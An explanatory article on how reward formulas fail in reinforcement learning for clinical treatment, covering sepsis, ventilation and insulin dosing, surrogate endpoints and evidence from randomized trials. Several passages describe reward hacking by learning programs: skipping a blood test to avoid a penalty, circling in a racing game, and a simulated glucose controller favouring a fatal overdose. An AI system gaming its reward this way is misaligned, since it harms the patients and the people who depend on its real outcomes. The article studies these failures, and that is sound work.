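# Reward design failures in reinforcement learning for clinical treatment decisions

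## What is a reward in a treatment-learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions. After each decision, the program receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts its choices to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have trained such programs to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes, fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, and settings for mechanical ventilators. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, contrast the method with supervised learning, where a program learns from a list of correct answers. A treatment-learning program has no such list, so it learns what counts as good treatment only from the reward. Someone has to write that reward as a formula, and the formula has often failed to match what matters to patients. Xu,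 Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, call this task reward engineering and describe it as the fundamental bottleneck in clinical reinforcement learning.

Sepsis is the field's most common test case. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, define it as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Many survivors have new physical, cognitive or mental health problems. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine and vasopressin that raise it. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs later, so the right dose depends on effects that appear only after days.

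### One patient in four-hour steps

Take an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman of 70 kilograms who reaches intensive care with pneumonia and a mean arterial pressure of 54 mmHg. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which for her comes to 2,100 mL. They recommend an initial pressure target of 65 mmHg and norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. Her first twelve hours might go like this:

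| Hour | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA score | Treatment over the next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 4.2 | 7 | 2,100 mL fluid, no vasopressor |
| 4 | 58 | 3.5 | 8 | 600 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| 8 | 62 | 2.9 | 10 | 300 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.22 µg/kg/min |
| 12 | 67 | 2.3 | 9 | 100 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.15 µg/kg/min |

Lactate is a blood measurement that tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen. It also helps to define septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Under *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a patient has septic shock if, despite enough fluid, they need vasopressors to maintain a pressure of 65 mmHg and have lactate above 2 mmol/L. The woman meets these criteria from hour 4. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades each of six organ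 systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, and higher scores are worse. A review titled *The SOFA score* reports that the score's designers wanted to describe organ failure over time and did not set out to predict who would die.

Suppose that at hour 12 her lungs begin to fail and the team puts her on a ventilator. Two of its settings recur in the research. FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the gas it delivers, and PEEP is the pressure it keeps in her lungs after she breathes out. For FiO2, the guidelines accept either a higher or a lower oxygen target because the trials did not settle which is better. A programmer who wants to reward "good oxygenation" therefore has no agreed number to put in the formula.

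### State, action, reward, return

The measurements at the start of each step make up the patient's *state*. The table shows three of them. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses 33 changing measurements and five fixed ones, which a neural network condenses together with the patient's history. The AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis system, instead sorts patients into 750 groups of similar cases. The way a program summarizes the patient can greatly affect which treatments it learns. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted the same sepsis records into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The treatments the program then learned matched those from the first run only 26% of the time.

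An *action* is the treatment over one step. Most sepsis studies divide fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 combinations. On Sun and Tang's scale, the woman's first action is the top fluid level with no vasopressor, and her second is the middle level of both. The program does not control antibiotics or anything else the team does. The four-hour step is a convention. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used it, one of them alongside a one-hour step. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, concede in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

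The *reward* is the number that follows each action. An *intermediate reward* arrives at every step, usually for a change in some measurement. If the woman's reward is the fall in her lactate, the first three steps give 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and the treatment looks like a success. If it is the fall in her SOFA score, the same care gives −1, −2 and +1 and looks like a failure. A *terminal reward* avoids the choice of measurement by giving zero until the record ends and then, typically, +100 if she survived and −100 if she died. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days, reasoning that this is what matters to patients. But the program then has only one number at the end from which to judge every dose, over an average of about 14 steps. Glucose control is easier in this respect, since a program can receive a reward at every step for keeping glucose within a target band.

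What the program tries to maximize is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over one patient's course, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward after the first action, rₙ is the reward after the last, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With a terminal reward, every term but the last is zero, so the return is γⁿrₙ. The discount factor is therefore part of the definition of good treatment. At γ = 0.95, a death after 13 steps lowers the return by 51 points and a death after 26 steps by only 26, so a treatment that merely postpones death gets a higher return, as does a survivor whose record ends early compared with one whose record runs long. At γ = 0.99, the AI Clinician's setting, the two deaths lower the return by 88 and 77 points, so timing matters much less.

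A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to a treatment, or to a probability for each treatment. The *behaviour policy* is the rule, however varied, that the clinicians in the records followed. The *value* of a policy is its average return. Gottesman and colleagues calculate this value for the doctors in their sepsis data, where 21% of patients died. With rewards of ±100, γ = 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, it is about 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30. Under these settings, a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 unless it also shortened the patients' stays, so these values can't be read as survival rates.

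### Why the learning happens away from patients

In its textbook form reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from action *a* in state *s*, and after every step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, s′. The estimates are certain to become correct only if the program tries every action in every state over and over. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions that means 18,750 combinations, among them no treatment at all for patients in deep shock. To reach them all a program must explore, and a common recipe is to pick an action at random some small fraction of the time. If that fraction were one in ten, a patient with 14 decisions ahead of her would have a 77% chance of receiving at least one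 dose drawn by lot.

No hospital could let a system learn by trial and error on patients. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most healthcare work learns from existing data because exploration is unsafe. Gottesman and colleagues object to experimenting with patients' lives before there is evidence that a new strategy may beat current practice. Researchers have used two substitutes for this experimentation.

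A treatment-learning system can learn from a simulator, a set of equations that stands in for the patient. Most insulin research uses one, because equations can describe fairly well how blood glucose responds to meals and insulin over a few hours. The program can try any dose, even a fatal one, without harming a patient. Nobody can write comparable equations for sepsis with much confidence. According to Komorowski and colleagues, decades of research have not settled how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when, or which targets to aim for.

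Most sepsis and ventilation research therefore relies on hospital records, especially MIMIC-III, an anonymized database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital that credentialed researchers can obtain. Gottesman and colleagues drew data on 19,275 sepsis patients from it. Learning from such records alone is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The program learns from what clinicians did and what happened next, but it cannot test what would have happened under a different treatment. Researchers must also estimate the finished policy's performance indirectly from the same records, which is called off-policy evaluation.

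The records also tend to make treatments look worse when sicker patients receive them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that severely ill septic patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse because they were sicker to begin with. A program that lacks some of the doctors' information about severity can wrongly learn that early fluids do harm. This problem, called *confounding*, is harder to correct when treatment involves a sequence of decisions.

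### Three faults that look alike

A trained policy may show a high return in evaluation yet recommend something a doctor would refuse to do. This has at least three possible causes, each with its own remedy, and the recommendation alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

**The reward specifies the wrong goal.** In an example from the 2019 guidelines, a program rewarded only for meeting blood-pressure targets may give harmful overdoses of vasopressor. In the woman's case, several times her actual dose of norepinephrine might bring her pressure to 65 mmHg within the first step and earn the full reward, because the formula has no term for the drug's effects on the rest of her body. Blood pressure here is a *surrogate*, a measurement used in place of an outcome that the patient experiences. Zhao gives an administrative example, in which a reward for short hospital stays can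 favour sending patients home too early.

**A reward can have a sound goal and still let a program avoid a penalty without meeting that goal.** *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical program that orders tests as well as treatments and loses reward when an infection worsens. Because the penalty depends on a blood test result, the program can avoid it by not ordering the test. Sepsis programs that control only fluids and vasopressors cannot do this, but the example warns of a risk in giving programs control over testing too.

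In both cases, the program maximizes a number, the *proxy reward*, that does not match the true objective. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program gains proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective. Riachi and colleagues describe a racing game in which a program that earned points for hitting targets circled one spot, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

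**The reward is right, but the data cannot show which action earns it.** Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 experiments that rewarded survival and penalized death. Few doctors would dispute that reward, yet the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the estimates for aggressive treatment were low. There were almost no cases of minimal treatment, so there was little data to correct an estimate that was too high. The update rule given earlier takes the *maximum* over actions, so it selects estimates that are too high and passes the error back to earlier states. Riachi and colleagues cite experiments in which offline programs overestimated the value of actions missing from their data, even when the data came from an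 optimal policy.

Changing the reward cannot add the patients missing from the records, and it can make their absence more damaging. Riachi and colleagues describe an earlier sepsis system whose reward subtracted points for high and rising SOFA scores. Very sick patients repeatedly lost points while doctors treated them aggressively, which made that treatment look even worse, and the records held no untreated patients to show that the alternative was worse. That system too advised lower doses for the most severely ill. A remedy for missing data has to change how the system chooses treatments. The AI Clinician's developers barred it from treatments that doctors had rarely given. In 513 of its 750 states, it recommends a treatment that doctors gave more than 5% of the time, while its advice in the other 237 has less support in the records.

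Poor treatment choices can also result from the set of actions a program is given. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it did so noticeably more often than doctors, apparently because it could identify patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to choose. The excess disappeared once the program could also give fluids and vasopressors.

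One way to tell a bad reward from missing data is to consider what the program would learn if it could experiment without limit and without harm. It would soon learn that untreated shock kills, and would stop advising against treatment. It would still recommend the vasopressor overdose, because the overdose does earn the reward, and it would discover the trick of skipping blood tests more easily. A simulator comes close to these conditions. When an insulin program fails there, the cause is much more likely to be the reward or the simulator's equations than missing records. With hospital records, a bad reward and missing data can both contribute to the same recommendation.

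## What had trials shown about treating to a lab value?

A randomized trial can show whether a measurement is a poor guide to treatment. Assigning treatment at random removes confounding, so neither group should start out sicker. If the group with better laboratory values then has more deaths, those values are a poor measure of success. Several large trials found this years before the AI Clinician, and they indicate that a reward built on glucose, oxygen or blood pressure would have favoured the treatment with more deaths.

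### Lower glucose, more deaths

Critically ill patients often develop high blood glucose, which is associated with a higher risk of death. In 2001 doctors at one academic hospital tested using insulin to lower it to normal. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* recounts that a target of 80 to 110 mg/dL reduced deaths among their 1,548 surgical intensive-care patients. A second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no fewer deaths. Professional organizations nevertheless recommended tight control, and intensive care units adopted it quickly. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, tight control also became a quality measure in the Surgical Care Improvement Program, which gave hospitals another reason to pursue the target.

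Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, then tested the practice on 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals in the NICE-SUGAR trial. One group received insulin to keep glucose between 81 and 108 mg/dL. The other received it only when glucose rose above 180. Glucose averaged 115 mg/dL in the intensive group and 144 in the conventional group. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the intensive group and 24.9% of the conventional group had died, or one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. A reward for near-normal glucose would have scored the intensive treatment higher.

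That treatment also caused far more severe hypoglycaemia (glucose of 40 mg/dL or less), which affected 6.8% of patients, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. The trial does not show that adding a penalty for low glucose would repair the reward. Finfer and colleagues recorded no long-term harm from these episodes, and the excess deaths were mostly cardiovascular. Finfer and colleagues suggest that lowering glucose with insulin may itself harm the heart and circulation, though they did not design the trial to establish a mechanism.

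Several other plausible rewards would not have reflected the harm either. The two groups spent the same median time in intensive care and the same average time on a ventilator, and similar numbers of patients developed new organ failures. Even the difference in deaths at 28 days, 22.3% against 20.8%, could have been due to chance.

A more recent trial, TGC-Fast, found neither the benefit seen in the 2001 trial nor the harm seen in NICE-SUGAR. *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction* reports that a target of 80 to 110 mg/dL showed no survival advantage over a limit of 215 mg/dL. Unlike many patients in the earlier trials that favoured tight control, the TGC-Fast patients did not receive early feeding through a vein, and their glucose was less elevated at the start. Whether lower glucose helps may therefore depend on how the hospital feeds its patients, which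 a program that only adjusts insulin does not control. Current guidelines recommend a target of 140 to 180 mg/dL.

In type 2 diabetes, the usual surrogate is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 people at high risk of heart disease to a target below 6.0% or one between 7.0% and 7.9%. The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%, according to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*. A reward based on HbA1c would have scored intensive treatment higher, but 257 people died in that group and 203 in the standard group, as MDedge reports.

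The cause of the deaths is still disputed. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* connects them to hypoglycaemia, which was more common under intensive treatment. MDedge reported that neither hypoglycaemia shortly before death nor any one drug clearly explained them, and NEJM Journal Watch attributed few of them to hypoglycaemia. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* argues for a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That conclusion depends on a statistical model of the switching, while the count of 257 deaths against 203 comes directly from the randomized groups.

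### Better oxygen and blood pressure, more deaths

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe lung failure in which fluid leaks into the air sacs. Doctors traditionally ventilated these patients with large breaths, which kept their blood well oxygenated. The ARDS Network, a group of US hospitals, compared an initial breath size, or tidal volume, of 12 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight with one of 6 mL. Patients on the larger breaths had better oxygenation in the first days, so a reward for oxygenation would have favoured large breaths. But of the 861 patients in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), 39.8% of those given large breaths died, compared with 31.0% of those given small ones.

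The likely explanation is that large breaths open more of the lung but also overstretch and injure it. Another measurement from the same patients, the pressure in the lungs at the end of inhalation, did agree with survival. It averaged 33 cm of water with large breaths and 25 with small ones, so rewarding low pressure would have led to the safer treatment. Nobody could have known with confidence beforehand which measurement to trust. Amato and colleagues had found fewer deaths with small breaths in a trial of 53 patients, but *Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation Strategies in ARDS* also lists several small trials that found no benefit.

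The blood-pressure case resembles the hypothetical vasopressor overdose described earlier, but it involved real patients. In septic shock, the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. In an early trial with 312 patients, it kept mean arterial pressure at 70 mmHg or above while patients needed less of other vasopressors. It also reduced how much blood the heart pumped and how much oxygen reached the tissues, but the investigators saw no serious consequences.

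A larger trial of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88 then enrolled 797 patients in 124 intensive care units. Doctors adjusted the drug to keep blood pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004) reported that 59% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo. The drug had raised blood pressure as expected, according to the review *Vasopressor Therapy*. A reward for reaching the pressure target with little norepinephrine would have favoured the drug.

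A simple approximation shows how pressure can improve while the patient gets worse:

mean arterial pressure ≈ blood flow from the heart × resistance of the vessels

If a drug raises resistance by 50% and flow falls by 20%, blood pressure still rises by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). The monitor shows an improvement even though the organs receive less blood. The events behind most of the difference in side effects between the groups included heart failure and reduced cardiac output.

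Doctors also tried a drug of this class in 398 patients whose shock came from a failing heart. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* reports that blood pressure rose but patients did no better, and the organizers stopped the trial. Researchers are now more wary of such results. In a recent trial of 91 patients with septic shock, methylene blue, which acts on the same chemical pathway, let doctors stop vasopressors sooner. *Vasopressor Therapy* still advises using it only in randomized trials, because no one has clearly shown that it benefits patients.

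### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

All of these measurements predict death to some degree. They can still mislead because a link seen in patients as they are may not hold once a treatment changes them.

A measurement may predict an outcome without causing it. Severe illness makes the body resist insulin and release more glucose, so high glucose can be a sign of severity without contributing to death. In that case, insulin lowers glucose without treating the illness. If glucose were only a sign of severity, tight control would have made no difference to mortality, as in TGC-Fast. The extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR suggest that another mechanism was involved.

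The treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that don't depend on the measured value. Low blood pressure starves organs of blood, so raising it can help, but 546C88 also reduced the heart's output. Large breaths improved oxygenation but also injured the lungs. Finfer and colleagues write more generally that a trial aimed at a risk factor tests a whole strategy, which "may have profound effects beyond its effect on the risk factor".

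Targeting a measurement is riskier with a learning program than in a trial. A trial tests one strategy, which doctors chose partly because they thought it was safe, whereas a program searches many strategies for the one that moves the measurement most. Training doesn't discourage a dose that moves it through a harmful mechanism unless the harm also lowers the reward.

### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of when a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives his definition, which in plain terms requires that a valid test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. The central condition is that, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. Let T stand for death, S for the surrogate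 and Z for the treatment. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where P(T | S) means the probability of death given the surrogate's value. Prentice wrote the condition for the rate of death at each moment, but the idea is the same. The surrogate must also predict death at all, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T). *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adds two further checks, that the treatment affects the surrogate and that it affects the outcome.

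A surrogate can predict the outcome and still fail the central condition. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the surrogate is whether a patient's blood pressure reaches its target.

| Group | Reached target | Deaths among them | Missed target | Deaths among them | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 300 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| New drug | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 140 (70%) | 460 (46%) |

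Patients who reach the target do better in both groups. Across the whole trial, 32% of them die, compared with 63% of those who miss it, so the correlation is strong. The drug also brings many more patients to the target. If the Prentice condition held, the death rates under standard care would apply to the new drug too, and its mortality would be

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

The actual figure is 46%. Among patients at the target, the death rate is 20% under standard care and 40% on the drug, so knowing a patient's treatment helps predict death even when their blood pressure is known. A program that earned one point for each patient at the target would average 0.8 points per patient on the drug and 0.5 under standard care, so it would choose the drug.

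Few real surrogates could meet this condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial rarely has enough patients to confirm it, because failing to detect a remaining treatment effect does not show that none exists. Comparing patients who reach a blood-pressure target only with a drug to those who reach it without one can also bring back the confounding that randomization removed, because the first group may be sicker.

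### Testing surrogates across trials

For these reasons statisticians also look at many trials together. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. They then ask how well a line such as

βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + error

fits the results. If it fits closely, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial gives a useful forecast of the effect on patients. Correlation among individual patients cannot supply that forecast.

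*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares the diabetes trials ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT. In ACCORD, HbA1c was 1.1 percentage points lower with intensive treatment than with standard treatment, and deaths were 22% higher. In ADVANCE, HbA1c was 0.6 points lower and deaths were 7% lower. In VADT, HbA1c was 1.5 points lower and deaths were 6.5% higher. Only the ACCORD difference in deaths was larger than chance could readily explain. If lower HbA1c reliably prevented death, VADT should have shown the greatest benefit. Intensive treatment also reached the same median HbA1c, 6.4%, in ACCORD and ADVANCE without having the same effect on deaths. Three trials with different patients and drugs are too few to estimate how HbA1c relates to deaths, but they give no support for using HbA1c as a stand-in for survival.

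HbA1c can still be a good surrogate for other outcomes. Another large trial, in people with newly diagnosed diabetes, found that strict control reduced damage to small blood vessels. A surrogate must therefore be validated for the specific outcome, type of patient and type of treatment. For example, evidence that norepinephrine helps patients by raising blood pressure would not have shown that 546C88 does too.

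*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for researchers who publish trials, summarizes these validation methods. It describes the Prentice criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Principal stratification, one of the alternatives, compares what would happen to the same patients under each treatment. One requirement is that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has affected the surrogate.

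### Counting deaths while the trial runs

The most direct protection is to judge a treatment by outcomes that matter to patients, even when doctors use another number to guide it. In NICE-SUGAR, doctors used glucose to adjust insulin, but the investigators judged the treatment by deaths from any cause at 90 days. The ARDS Network likewise adjusted breath size but judged the treatment by deaths and days free of the ventilator.

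Large trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that compares harms between the groups during treatment and can recommend stopping. The 546C88 trial ended early after its board reviewed the results. ACCORD's board led the organizers to end intensive treatment after an average of about three and a half years instead of the planned five. The ARDS Network, by contrast, stopped its trial because patients on small breaths were clearly doing better.

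A monitoring board does not catch every harm in time. In NICE-SUGAR, an independent statistician analysed deaths after 1,500 and 4,000 patients had reached day 90. The guideline for stopping was a difference of three standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the result could vary by chance. The final difference of 2.6 percentage points was only about 2.3 standard errors. The trial therefore had to run to its end to reveal the harm, which could affect a great many people because the treatment was already in wide use.

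### Ranking outcomes instead of adding them

Trials often combine several outcomes into one measure, which can hide an increase in deaths. ACCORD's main result counted non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths together. On this measure the intensive group did slightly better, even though more of its patients died: 352 patients had one of these events, compared with 371 in the other group.

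A weighted sum can give death a larger penalty, but enough small gains will still outweigh it. Suppose a formula subtracts one point per day for each mg/dL of average glucose, and 1,000 points for a death. In NICE-SUGAR, patients typically received the treatment for 4.2 days, so the intensive group's average glucose, which was 29 mg/dL lower, would give it an advantage of about 122 points per patient. Its 2.6 extra deaths per 100 patients would subtract only 26 points per patient. The treatment with more deaths would score higher unless the penalty for each death exceeded about 4,700 points.

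The *win ratio* replaces weights with a ranking. Statisticians pair every patient in one group with every patient in the other and compare each pair on death first. If one patient died, or died sooner, the other wins. Only if death does not separate them does the comparison move to the next outcome, such as kidney failure, and then to milder ones. The win ratio is the number of wins for the new treatment divided by the number of losses. A variant called *win odds* counts each tie as half a win and half a loss:

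win odds = (wins + ½ ties) / (losses + ½ ties)

Better laboratory values can outweigh extra deaths across a whole trial, even though they cannot do so within a single pair of patients. Suppose each group has 100 patients, with 10 deaths on the new treatment and 5 on the old, and survivors on the new treatment have the better laboratory value in 60% of comparisons. Of the 10,000 pairs, the new treatment wins 450 and loses 950 on death. Both patients survive in 8,550 pairs, of which the new treatment wins 5,130 and loses 3,420 on the laboratory value. If the remaining 50 pairs count as ties, the win odds are 1.28 in favour of the new treatment, although it had twice as many deaths.

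A re-analysis of ACCORD had a milder form of this problem. *Intensive glycemic control and kidney disease risk* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ranked death first, then kidney failure, then progressively smaller losses of kidney function. The death rate was 18% higher under intensive treatment, but the win odds were 1.03, which only slightly favoured standard treatment and could be due to chance. With 622 deaths among 9,848 patients, both patients survived in nearly nine out of ten pairs, so kidney measurements decided most comparisons. A trial that uses the win ratio therefore still needs to report deaths separately.

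Ranking also does not translate directly into a reward. It compares two patients to determine which fared better, while the standard return is a sum of rewards for one patient. A designer who adds a laboratory reward to a penalty for death has to choose the weights, which determine how much laboratory improvement will offset a death.

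## How do rewards for insulin dosing fail in simulated patients?

Insulin dosing for diabetes is one case in which designers choose such weights and train a program on them. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the person has to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can quickly lead to coma or death. In a closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, a wearable sensor measures glucose, a program decides each insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Most commercial systems are only partly closed, because the wearer still has to tell the system about meals.

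### The simulated patient

Most researchers train these programs on the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its equations follow glucose from the stomach into the blood and tissues, and insulin from under the skin into the blood. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, by Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, describes how the modellers created the virtual patients from measurements of 204 people without diabetes. They simulated diabetes by removing insulin production, raising resting glucose by 50 mg/dL on average, and weakening insulin's effect by a third, then drew new patients at random from the resulting range. US regulators accept the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*).

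*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used a free version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes, the program received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. It received no information about meals, which varied in size and timing, so it had to infer them from rising glucose. It also had no way to raise glucose, so after giving too much insulin it could only stop dosing and wait for the next meal.

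The free version of the simulator does not model exercise, and in Fox and colleagues' experiments the virtual patients never eat sugar when their glucose drops, though real people do. They also warn that the simulator may not capture how a patient's body changes over time. Toffanin, Magni and Cobelli used a version that varies insulin sensitivity within and between days.

### The Magni risk function

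Fox and colleagues built their reward from the Magni risk function, which converts a glucose reading *b*, in mg/dL, into a risk score:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.35506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The reward was this score with a minus sign. (The formula in their paper has a misplaced bracket; this is the version that Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022) give in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*.) Risk is zero at 139 mg/dL and rises on both sides:

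| Glucose (mg/dL) | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 139 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 359 | 75 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 22 | 50 |

Because of the logarithm, risk rises faster when glucose falls than when it climbs. A logarithm depends on ratios, so halving glucose from 140 to 70 mg/dL adds about as much risk as doubling it to 280, although the rise is twice as large in mg/dL. If glucose then falls another 30, from 70 to 40, the risk goes from 22 to 75, but if it climbs another 30, from 280 to 310, the risk goes only from 22 to 29. This makes clinical sense, since a severe low is an emergency and a high does most of its damage slowly.

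The exact weight given to low glucose relative to high glucose is a convention. Fox and colleagues report that the constants in their risk function were chosen to give 70 and 280 mg/dL equal risk. An older function of the same kind, which the review *Diabetes Technology* describes, scales glucose so that 20 and 600 mg/dL are equally far from the zero-risk point, which it places at 112.5 instead of 139. Neither choice is based on how many people were harmed at each level, so a program's ideal glucose depends partly on which formula its designer picked.

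### Why a fatal overdose earned the best return

The Magni reward is never positive, which is a serious fault when a simulation can end early. A run stops if glucose reaches a level the patient could not survive, and the program then receives no more penalties. Fox and colleagues recognized that a program could maximize its return by driving glucose to a dangerous level as fast as possible, so they subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL.

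Three invented runs show how the penalty works. One patient has good control for ten days, or 2,880 steps, at an average risk of 6.5. Another stays at 400 mg/dL for the same ten days. A third receives an overdose and dies within two hours, or 24 steps, at an average risk of 100. For simplicity, risk is constant within each run. The discounted columns use Fox and colleagues' discount factor, γ = 0.99.

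| Run | Plain sum, no penalty | Plain sum, with penalty | Discounted, no penalty | Discounted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good control | −18,720 | −18,720 | −650 | −650 |
| Stuck at 400 mg/dL | −144,000 | −144,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Fatal overdose | −2,400 | −102,400 | −2,143 | −81,500 |

Without the penalty or discounting, the overdose has by far the best score. With the penalty, it scores well below good control but still above ten days at 400 mg/dL.

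Discounting limits how many points a long life can lose. At γ = 0.99 the weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 100, so a constant risk of 6.5 subtracts at most 650 points. Good control then scores better than the overdose even without a penalty. The overdose scores better only when the alternative is bad control, but a program that has just started training controls glucose badly, so at first it is choosing between bad control and the overdose. Fox and colleagues chose the discount factor and the penalty together, by trial and error.

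In a test on six virtual patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures (ten-day runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%. Discounting probably helps explain why the rate without the penalty was only 4.2% under a reward that favours death. Another reason is that the researchers discarded versions of the program that let glucose leave the range of 30 to 1,000 mg/dL in validation runs.

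Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty when they adapted a trained program to a new patient, and instead added 100 points to every reward. Surviving another step then adds to the total reward as long as risk stays below 100, which means glucose between about 33 and 620 mg/dL. The constant matters only because runs can differ in length. If they were all the same length, every policy would gain the same amount.

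Viroonluecha and colleagues saw the same fault with the older risk function. Their program learned to inject more insulin to stop the negative rewards. They found a termination penalty unsatisfactory because its size must be tuned to the expected length of a run and, in the extreme, would have to outweigh a lifetime of small losses. They chose a reward that gives one point for each reading in a safe range, zero outside it, and −100 at lethal levels, so a longer life in range always earns more.

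### Time in range and distance from a target

A point for each reading in range is a direct way to reward *time in range*, the share of time that glucose spends within a target band, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. Doctors use the same measure to judge treatment. Fox and colleagues tried it as a reward, along with distance from a target value, and found that the Magni reward led to less hypoglycaemia. They give no figures for the comparison, but the formulas suggest a reason:

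| Reward for one reading | 40 mg/dL | 140 mg/dL | 240 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from a target of 140 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Negative Magni risk | −75 | 0 | −14 |

Either alternative penalizes a dangerous low and a moderate high equally. Time in range also gives a program no extra reward for keeping glucose well above 70. A program that keeps glucose near the bottom of the range to avoid highs after meals loses no reward until glucose falls below 70, and then loses no more than it would for a high.

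Time in range can mislead as a measure of success too. In Fox and colleagues' tests, a conventional controller that received meal announcements kept glucose in range 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the learning program without announcements. But it also spent 3.2% of the time below 70, against 0.7% for the program. (All four figures are medians.)

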